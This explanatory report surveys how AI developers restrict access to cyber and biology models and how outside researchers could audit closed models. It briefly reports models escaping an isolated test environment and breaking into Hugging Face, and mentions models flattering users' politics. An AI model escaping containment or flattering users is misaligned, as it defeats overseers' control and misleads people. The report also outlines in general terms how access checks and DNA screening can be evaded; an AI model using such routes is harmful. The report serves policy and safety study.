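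In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Glasswing then had about 200 partners, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

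Anthropic has since tried two ways of reaching more defenders. In August it let business customers run security scans with Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. The customer chooses code it owns, the model examines it in the background, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky because a malicious user can't steer the model into writing an exploit. Because the restriction applies to the model's output, Anthropic doesn't need to vet every user as closely. But defenders can't ask Mythos follow-up questions or use it to investigate an attack in progress.

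The other way is to give many more people direct access. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less capable models for vetted users. In October it added the Mythos models and divided the programme into three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
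| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
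| Main security duties | Multi-factor login, new API keys at least every seven days | Also login that resists phishing, background checks, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic | Also single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require login methods that resist phishing (the use of fake messages or websites to steal login details) and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. An API key works like a password for software, so anyone who steals one could use the defender's access.

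Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, physical damage, and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. The ordinary safeguards in other fields, such as biology, also still apply to approved users. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews each applicant in collaboration with the US government.

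### Which defenders miss out?

Small teams have more trouble meeting these conditions. A testing firm that lacks an established accreditation can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provides a recent client reference or similar evidence. A tester who works alone can't apply for that tier, however skilled. Defense Access is available, after an identity check, to independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and people who hunt for bugs for rewards.

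The rules also affect organisations that buy security services. A security firm needs separate approval for each service or product it wants to offer customers. Its staff may use Claude to do the work and hand over a finished report, but the firm can't yet sell a product that lets customers prompt the model freely. A water company or small bank may therefore depend on whether Anthropic approves its contractor.

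Selective access also affects competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes it as a new source of power in an industry where companies used to compete through talent, data and infrastructure. A firm gains an advantage if an AI company gives it a better model before its rivals.

In September OpenAI responded by promising subsidies worth $1 billion for access, training and technical help, mostly aimed at defenders with little money, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak, and that OpenAI wanted the subsidies used within six months. Because a small team may not know what to do with a powerful model, OpenAI is also running a pilot with a US centre that shares information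 about cyber threats among public bodies. The subsidies lower the cost, but the six months aren't over, so it is too early to judge how many small organisations they will make more secure.

Defenders can also get access through security vendors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the company supplies its cyber models to businesses that build them into products and services defenders already use. By September, partners had announced more than 35 such products and services. A utility can benefit from these without employing anyone who would qualify for direct access, but it has to trust both the vendor and OpenAI.

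### How often do the checks go wrong?

A check can fail by refusing a genuine defender or by admitting an attacker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that, before the latest expansion, many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. In an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work even by users it had approved.

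Anthropic gives no rate for either error on its current page. The waiting times it lists are targets rather than measurements, and it warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. An unsuccessful applicant can try again after seven days. These delays may not matter to a company planning next year's security tests, but for one that applies after discovering a break-in, even a two-day wait could cover the most urgent part of the response. Anthropic reduces the delay for people seeking a higher tier by giving them any lower tier they qualify for while they wait.

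Admitting someone with bad intentions is the harder error to measure. Neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's August announcement estimates how often this happens. They also don't give the shares of defenders and attackers that their checks admit, so the earlier worked comparison can't be applied to the real programmes from these documents alone.

Identity documents and professional certificates show who somebody is and whether they have the right skills, but not what they will do next. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access requires more confidence about which systems a customer is targeting and whether the work is authorised. Anthropic asks organisations applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. A dishonest employee could still run a test without this approval, which an honest firm would get anyway.

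An attacker could also steal a verified defender's account, so both companies impose security duties on their customers. Since September, individual members of Daybreak have had to use a hardware security key, a small device that proves they are the person logging in. Anthropic limits Red Team and Specialized Access to members of the team named in the organisation's application. If the organisation has more users on its API account than its limit allows, all of the account's workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. These measures make it harder for access to spread, but they depend partly on what organisations declare about themselves.

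Even a trustworthy user can't guarantee that the model will stay within bounds. In July, OpenAI's own models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't among them, but it acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry a risk not only of misuse but also of misalignment, where the model does something that neither its developer nor its user wants. OpenAI advises customers to run security work away from sensitive systems and the open internet, to specify which systems the model may access, and to monitor its actions. Johnson reports that OpenAI included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training to teach the model to respect such limits.

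### Who sees the defenders' work?

Monitoring is supposed to catch what the initial checks miss, but it may expose confidential material to the provider. A penetration tester's session could contain a client's unfixed vulnerabilities and instructions for exploiting them. To an attacker, those records would be nearly as useful as access to the model. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's October programme as an exchange in which security professionals accept closer surveillance of their work to get models without the usual filters.

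Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data to help detect and limit misuse. It exempts organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and it plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. By default, people must also be able to review activity that an automated system has flagged. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support this, so most Bedrock customers can't join the programme.

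OpenAI got into a dispute over such data in the autumn of 2026. According to Johnson, it told members that it would soon start using Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including their safeguards, even if people had opted out of sharing their data. Some users were angry because they thought OpenAI might train models on their work and then compete with their businesses.

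Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still keep their Daybreak sessions out of model training. He said the company would use the data to prevent abuse and would not train on defenders' work. This answers the main complaint, but it also confirms that opting out of training doesn't stop OpenAI from using the data for safety purposes. Customers may find it hard to check that safety use doesn't include training, because many safeguards are themselves trained models and OpenAI's original message had described strengthening safeguards as one way of improving its models.

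A defender who can't accept these conditions can run an open-weight model privately, as Hugging Face did after the July attack, but that model may be less capable. Monitoring makes a provider willing to offer its strongest model, but it can also drive away the defenders with the most sensitive work.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Organisations with access have found many flaws in their own software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

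The companies reported these results themselves, and the results don't show what the partners would have found with another model. However, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compared the partners with excluded companies and also found a benefit from Glasswing access.

Progress is slower in open-source software, where maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic uses its models to scan this software and pays outside security firms to check some of the results. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported the following totals for the previous twelve months.

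| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers received after review | 1,862 |
| Findings that maintainers received without independent review | 3,225 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings with a known patch | 629 |

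Maintainers had received 5,087 reports in total, and about 12% of the reported findings had a known patch. About three quarters of the possible vulnerabilities had neither been reviewed externally nor reached a maintainer. Patches also protect only the users who install them.

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and the company gave three reasons at the time for the low number. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public, and many reports were recent. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses some patches. And many maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November the 90 days had passed for all the flaws in the May total, so the first reason no longer applied to them, although many newer reports were still within the 90 days.

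The delay is much shorter when organisations repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security tool, users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. This suggests that some of the defensive benefit doesn't require a restricted model.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws found had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust its numbers without seeing the details. He also disputes that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. If he is right about that, reserving Mythos for verified defenders helps defenders less, and denies attackers less, than Anthropic believes. As evidence of Mythos's abilities, Anthropic's May update cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the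 first model to complete both of the institute's simulations of multistep cyberattacks. But those simulations test whether a model can carry out an attack, not whether it finds more flaws in real software.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. He found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical severity, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same set. He also found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. The ledger showed 202 fixes, but the dashboard showed 421.

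Anthropic's high confirmation rate, 94.2% in November, is compatible with Garrity's findings because Anthropic counts a bug as confirmed if an outside firm judges it real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't consider it worth fixing. Garrity describes an example from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos reported. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

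If Anthropic's dashboard figures are accurate, known patches rose by 208 between Garrity's review and 2 November, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports, even with no new ones. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong and some fixes were not counted, but more reports alone will not make this software much safer.

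OpenAI describes a better record for GPT-6 Cyber. According to Johnson, the model's finds included at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, and it developed exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The owners have patched all of them. These examples show that large numbers of flaws can be fixed. But like Anthropic's open-source scans, they mainly show what a model can do when its developer chooses the targets, and are weaker evidence of how much verified customers achieve with their own access.

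The evidence therefore supports giving priority to people who can repair important software, as well as those who are good at finding its flaws. Anthropic moved in that direction in October with free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help defend critical infrastructure. When it announced these measures, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

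## Can biological models and data be shared with legitimate scientists only?

A language model can refuse a request for help with an attack, but many of the AI tools that biologists use cannot. A protein or genome model takes a biological sequence or structure and returns a prediction or a new design. The input doesn't reveal what the user wants the result for, so the developer can't train the model to refuse people who want to cause an epidemic. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that most of the protection has to come from outside such models. They consider control over access the most important safeguard, because a developer can enforce most of the others only while it controls the model.

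During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants of the virus would escape immunity. Such predictions help vaccine designers, but they could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Researchers have since used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown experimentally that it works. Restrictions on these tools therefore guard mainly against an ability that experts expect but nobody has demonstrated.

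Many biological models come from academic groups, which are used to publishing their weights and often have to. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that most scientific journals and many funders require open data and tools. An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI tools for biology from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. It found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get, which suggests that developers rarely considered misuse when deciding what to publish.

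### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological threats. A developer who follows the framework rates the model's risk, decides whether to hand over the full model or host it behind an API, and then checks users as strictly as the risk and type of access require.

To rate a tool, the developer starts from a list of possible misuses for eight types of tool. A protein-engineering tool, for example, could help someone make a toxin more harmful, and a tool that predicts a pathogen's properties could show which changes would make it more virulent. The more a tool would help with such a misuse, the higher its level. Its level may also rise if the developer trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across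 many kinds of organism. Ideally, biosecurity experts would also judge an attacker's chance of succeeding with the tool, but many developers have no such experts to consult.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
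| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Each kind of user has to pass certain checks, and the stricter categories include the checks of the looser ones:

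- An identifiable, legitimate user has a working e-mail address or phone number and belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. An institutional e-mail address can show this, and so can a reasonable explanation.
- A user with a reason to access the tool also proves their identity in a call or with a government document. They show a link to the scientific community, for example through publications, conferences or an employer with a relevant mission, and complete a training module on misuse if one exists.
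- A user with a specific project also supplies evidence of it, such as grant documents or a colleague who can confirm the plans.

For tools above level 1, API users go through the checks required to get the full model of a tool one level lower. The checks are lighter because the host can still notice an unusual number of requests, flag designs that involve a dangerous pathogen, and question the user or withhold the answer. Google DeepMind already makes a similar distinction with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

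Someone who receives a full model could pass it on, so the framework also covers licences. The licence for a level 2 tool should allow sharing only with other legitimate users, and licences at levels 3 and 4 should forbid any sharing. But one recipient who breaks the licence can make the tool public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Carter and Butchello therefore also suggest protected systems in which scientists can work with the weights but not export them.

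Even the strictest checks for AI tools are looser than those used by companies that make DNA to order. When a customer orders a sequence that resembles a pathogen's, these companies often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval. Carter and Butchello accept weaker checks for AI tools because a tool provides only a design, not physical material.

### An invented tool and two applicants

Suppose a university group builds a model that predicts which mutations would let a cattle virus escape antibodies. The model could help someone make the virus harder to control, and the group trained it on thousands of its own new measurements. But the model works for only one family of viruses. The group settles on level 3.

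The first applicant works for a five-person diagnostics company in Kenya that opened last year. She wants to enter sequences from a local outbreak and see whether the current vaccine will still work. An API is enough for this, so she only has to be identifiable and legitimate, and doesn't need publications or expensive processors. She has no institutional e-mail address, but the group checks her phone number and the company's website and accepts her explanation of her job.

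The second applicant is a postdoctoral researcher at a large university who wants the weights to retrain the model on his own data. He has to give a reason, prove his identity on a video call and show his publications. He then signs a licence that forbids him to share the model.

Now suppose the Kenyan company also wants the weights. Its employee has published nothing, but the framework lets a reviewer accept the company's mission or another reasonable explanation in place of publications, so the result depends on the reviewer. A system that only matched e-mail addresses against a list of universities would have denied her even API access.

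If the group had chosen level 4, the postdoctoral researcher would need a documented project, and the company would need to give a reason and pass the stricter identity check just to use the API. The rating therefore matters as much as the checks, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established way to assign it. At either level, a malicious researcher with a real job and a plausible project could get the weights.

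### Know Your Scientist

In NTI's framework, whoever distributes the model does the checking. That is hard for a small laboratory whose staff change every few years. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would give much of the work to the applicant's employer. They borrow from the "know your customer" rules under which banks must verify who their customers are, refuse people under sanctions and look for suspicious transactions. Their proposal has three tiers:

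1. Institutions vouch for their researchers. A scientist applies through a university, hospital, company or government laboratory, which confirms the scientist's identity, role and intended use. The model's host decides which institutions it trusts and demands more of them for riskier models. It refuses people and organisations on government exclusion lists, as well as anyone with a conviction under biological weapons laws.
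2. The host screens outputs. Software compares each generated sequence with those of known pathogens and looks for signs of a hazardous function.
3. The host monitors behaviour over months or years. It looks for repeated warnings or for activity that doesn't fit the research the user described, and a person reviews the case before anyone loses access.

Feldman and colleagues include output screening even though they don't trust it to decide what is dangerous. People can get around keyword filters, comparison with known pathogens misses new designs, and no software can reliably tell from a sequence whether it would cause disease. They therefore treat a warning as a reason to ask questions. If someone developing an influenza vaccine generates a sequence that resembles a viral protein, a reviewer can confirm the purpose and let the work continue. The reviewer should investigate further if the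 same sequence comes from someone who claimed to study mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

Filters can improve, but their developers have to keep up with better design tools. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used AI to redesign hazardous proteins, and the systems that screen DNA orders didn't reliably detect the new versions. After the researchers disclosed the problem, revised systems did substantially better.

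Institutions have a reason to vet carefully, because a host can stop trusting an institution that repeatedly vouches for people who break the rules. Hosts would also share a list of banned users and institutions, so that a person banned from one service couldn't move to another. But a scientist whom one host wrongly bans could then lose access everywhere, and Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to each host.

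The banking comparison shows that banks can check customers' identities and still handle a huge volume of ordinary business. But Feldman and colleagues give no figure for how much crime the checks prevent. They also concede that a state could set up a front institution and that a patient insider would be hard to detect. They expect the scheme to work best against people acting alone, who may not find an institution willing to vouch for them.

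### Controls on data

Governments could also restrict the data that models learn from and leave most models open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for this purpose. The scheme, which also appeared in *Science* in February 2026, is based on evidence that a biological model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of that data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. When researchers trained it further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

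| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None, though monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on how much a user can download |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, with a hardware key for login |
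| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of each use, inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, inside a more closely monitored trusted research environment |

The vast majority of biological data would be at BDL-0, and the rules would apply only to new data. The higher levels mostly cover data from experiments that measure what a mutation does, such as how strongly a mutated viral protein binds to human cells. These experiments take money and laboratory skill, while computing power and code are now widely available, so Bloomfield and colleagues think data may be one of the best places to intervene. Data controls could also make it safer to publish the weights of a general model, if attackers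 can't get the data needed to add a dangerous ability.

This argument assumes that a model needs measurements of function to learn dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, controls on new measurements will achieve less, because large collections of viral sequences are already public. NTI also considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover much more of biology.

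### Working on data without taking it away

A trusted research environment is a secure computer system that lets scientists analyse data they cannot download. An approved scientist signs an agreement about the purpose of the work, logs in with more than a password, and sends code to an isolated machine that accepts no connections from the internet. The system records every job. Before any result leaves, a person or program checks that it doesn't reveal protected data. For pathogen data, the check would also look for dangerous sequences and protocols.

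Health researchers already work this way through OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States, which let them study sensitive health records without receiving copies. Both show that useful research is possible under such rules, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that they don't involve training large AI models. That would require expensive processors inside the secure system or a partnership with a large cloud company.

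Trained models can also leak information, because their weights retain much of what they learned. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid scientists to export the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Scientists could publish findings from such a model, but others could test the model only inside the secure system.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, according to the company's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It is a language model for research in biology and medicine, so it can refuse requests, unlike a sequence model. OpenAI also restricts who can use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that only qualified business customers in the United States could use it at first. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against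 abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments.

In September, OpenAI made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). They need an Enterprise or Business agreement and separate approval (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). In October, the company added sponsored access for academic laboratories, but only those at US universities can apply (OpenAI, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Organisations that don't need the most capable biology model can apply for a separate tier to use the company's general models for biological work (OpenAI, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

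Another programme, Rosalind Biodefense, gives free API access to teams that build defences against epidemics, such as early detection systems. Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and mission-driven commercial teams from any country can apply. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders, among the first participants. OpenAI also gives access to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development. The announcement describes these groups' plans but reports no results.

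One early result comes from work with Scripps Research and the company PerturbAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 copies of the model, working as agents, analysed what happened in mouse brains when scientists disrupted 1,947 genes. The model's explanations still need laboratory tests. If they are correct, they will show that the model is useful to approved scientists, but not that the approval process keeps out dangerous ones.

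Approval also leaves open which questions a verified biologist should be able to ask. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biological requests into three sets. Models should answer ordinary biology questions for everyone, but questions about general methods of engineering viruses only for verified scientists. They should refuse to help even those scientists obtain live high-risk pathogens or evade the screening of DNA orders, with a possible exception for specially vetted biosecurity experts who test safeguards. Specialists wrote 542 prompts to test whether models make these distinctions correctly. The developer of a sequence model can't separate requests so neatly and has to rely more on who the user is.

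### CEPI's platform

CEPI is building a Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a system of AI agents, data and biological models meant to speed up vaccine development. Its users will include researchers, health officials and manufacturers around the world. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes CEPI's plan for stricter checks for riskier data and tools. The same controls will protect patients' data and trade secrets, so CEPI can add biosecurity duties to contracts it would need anyway.

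CEPI also plans an AI agent that watches the system and flags possible risks. CEPI is working with RAND, a research organisation, to identify how someone might misuse the platform. Technical development has only just begun, so there is no evidence yet on whether the checks work or how many scientists they delay. CEPI already knows many future users through its grants and partnerships, which is an advantage over a public service.

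### Scientists outside well-known institutions

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the people they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, one wanted a human reviewer instead of purely automated checks, and another participant in the project called for free or cheap access. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting a model can be fairer than publishing it, because a scientist with a laptop can use an API but may not be able to run the weights. Hosting works well for people who only want predictions, but it helps less if they need to study or substantially alter the model.

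Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher or visiting scholar. But many institutions would probably refuse, because their access would suffer if that person misused the model, while the benefits might go mostly to the researcher. A refusal would also count against the researcher, since the proposal treats it as a sign that the person may be risky. Feldman and colleagues also argue that people without an affiliation have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. This argument is more convincing for the few most dangerous tools than for biological AI in general.

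Flexible rules let reviewers make exceptions for unfamiliar laboratories, but also let them favour familiar ones. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules that leave little room for local judgement, and CEPI promises objective criteria in advance. But participants at a workshop that CEPI held with the World Health Organization in Nairobi in March 2026 wanted decisions about trust to take account of local circumstances. One way to reconcile these aims would be to fix what applicants must prove but accept different kinds of evidence, roughly as NTI's list of checks does.

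Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of what they study. Others pointed out that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government. The choice of who runs the checks therefore affects how fair the system is.

### Delay and cost

Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider a request for human genetic data, and that scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Their proposal would guarantee a deadline for decisions and an appeal to a neutral body. It would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when a delay could lead to deaths.

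Feldman and colleagues answer that most scientists would need only one approval, and that researchers already seek permission for laboratory work and grants. NTI's framework also keeps most tools in the lower levels, where users would at most have to register. None of the three proposals measures how long its checks would take or how many legitimate scientists would give up on getting access.

Someone also has to pay for reviewers, lawyers and computers. NTI wants funders to subsidise hosting for developers who follow the framework, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared research environment for small laboratories. Restrictions can also make it harder for researchers to publish. One US national laboratory runs a detailed model of epidemics only for federal agencies, and its staff told Carter and Butchello that few journals would publish results from a model that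 others couldn't inspect. Reviewers could use a managed platform to examine such models, but journals would have to accept that as a substitute for open publication.

### Tools that anyone can already download

Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme can't control a model with public weights, and checks on a new tool achieve little if attackers can download an equally good one. The US government could make hosted access a condition of research funding, or use export controls to keep the most capable future models off the open internet. Feldman and colleagues expect this to slow but not prevent the spread of dangerous abilities.

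The objection is strongest for general protein and genome models, which already have openly available alternatives. It is weaker for a model trained on new, unpublished experiments on dangerous pathogens, because an attacker would have to repeat the experiments to build a substitute. NTI's framework and the Biosecurity Data Levels both reserve their strictest controls for such cases. If developers apply them accurately, those controls will apply to a small number of tools and datasets that attackers can't easily replace.

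A design from an open tool is also harmless until somebody makes the molecule, so screening DNA orders can catch some of what access checks miss. But Chan and colleagues describe gaps in this screening too. A customer can split the order for a dangerous sequence among several companies, and a laboratory with its own DNA synthesizer may not need to order it at all. Feldman and colleagues add that people could have the DNA made abroad, and conclude that biosecurity needs checks at both the design and production stages.

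## Can outside researchers study a closed model in depth without holding its weights?

The programmes for cybersecurity and biology let approved people use a model. Researchers who want to know how a model works, or whether its developer's safety claims are true, often need more than its answers. Shevlane suggested in 2022 that developers could run outsiders' research tools for them, and two later works examined what such an arrangement should offer. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager called for research APIs, which would show more of a model than commercial APIs do, as Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recount in *NNsight and NDIF*. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, then set out what auditors can do with different degrees of access:

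- With black-box access, they send the system inputs and study its outputs.
- With white-box access, they can inspect and change everything inside the model, and copy its weights.
- With de facto white-box access, they can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights. A research API aims to provide this.
- With outside-the-box access, they see how the developer built and tested the system, including its code, documents and training data.

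Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for anything between the first two, such as an API that reveals some probabilities.

### What different studies need

To repeat an experiment, a researcher needs the same version of the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites a test of recognising prime numbers in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.

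Some studies need output probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the system around it then picks one. Suppose a camper in a story forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To learn whether the model understands the situation, a researcher can check whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The text of the answer shows only the word the system picked. A doctor who wants to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis also needs the probabilities, because asking the model for a percentage doesn't reliably reveal them.

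Activations are the numbers a network produces internally while it processes an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can test many conversations but may miss the ones that would trigger flattery. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to detect whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier can't find this information, that is stronger evidence that the model won't use it.

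Gradients measure how much a small change to each number in a network would alter the result. They show an auditor which way to adjust an input to make the model fail, so the auditor can find failures much faster than by trial and error. Fine-tuning can reveal dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

Training data can show where a model's fault came from. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Even someone who has downloaded a model's weights can't examine its training data unless the developer shares that too.

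The table combines these needs with Casper and colleagues' categories.

| What the study needs | Commercial API | Research API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries to a fixed version | If the host keeps the version available | If the host keeps the version available | Yes |
| Output probabilities | Sometimes, and often only for the likeliest tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Activations | No | Yes | Yes |
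| Gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | On some services, within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and development records | No | Only if the developer shares them separately | Only if the developer shares them separately |
| A copy to keep | No | No | Yes |

Researchers may also want several models from the same developer. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) calls for access to older versions, the base model (the version before the developer trains it to behave like an assistant), and families of models of different sizes, which help researchers predict what larger models will do. A developer can provide all of these through an API.

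Black-box access is enough for some audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum. It works regardless of a model's design, shows how the system would behave in practice, and creates fewer risks than stronger access. An auditor can prove that a chatbot gives dangerous advice by finding one example, but can't prove that it never will from any finite number of good answers. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access provides better evidence on that question, and also helps auditors find failures, explain a model's decisions and trace faults to their causes. They accept that today's methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, so white-box access makes a claim of safety easier to support but doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

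### How a research API works

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a working research API for models whose weights are already public. Researchers reach it through NNsight, a free software library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how the two handle an experiment:

1. The researcher writes code that specifies which numbers inside the model to read or change, in the style of PyTorch, the programming tool that most AI researchers already use.
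2. NNsight doesn't run this code at once. It turns it into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points where each one connects to the model. At some points the experiment reads a value from the model, and at others it puts a value back.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, whose computers have already loaded the model.
4. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations between the model's own steps. An experiment can't contain a loop, such as using a late result to alter an earlier step on which that result depends.
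5. The researcher receives only the values that the code marked for saving.

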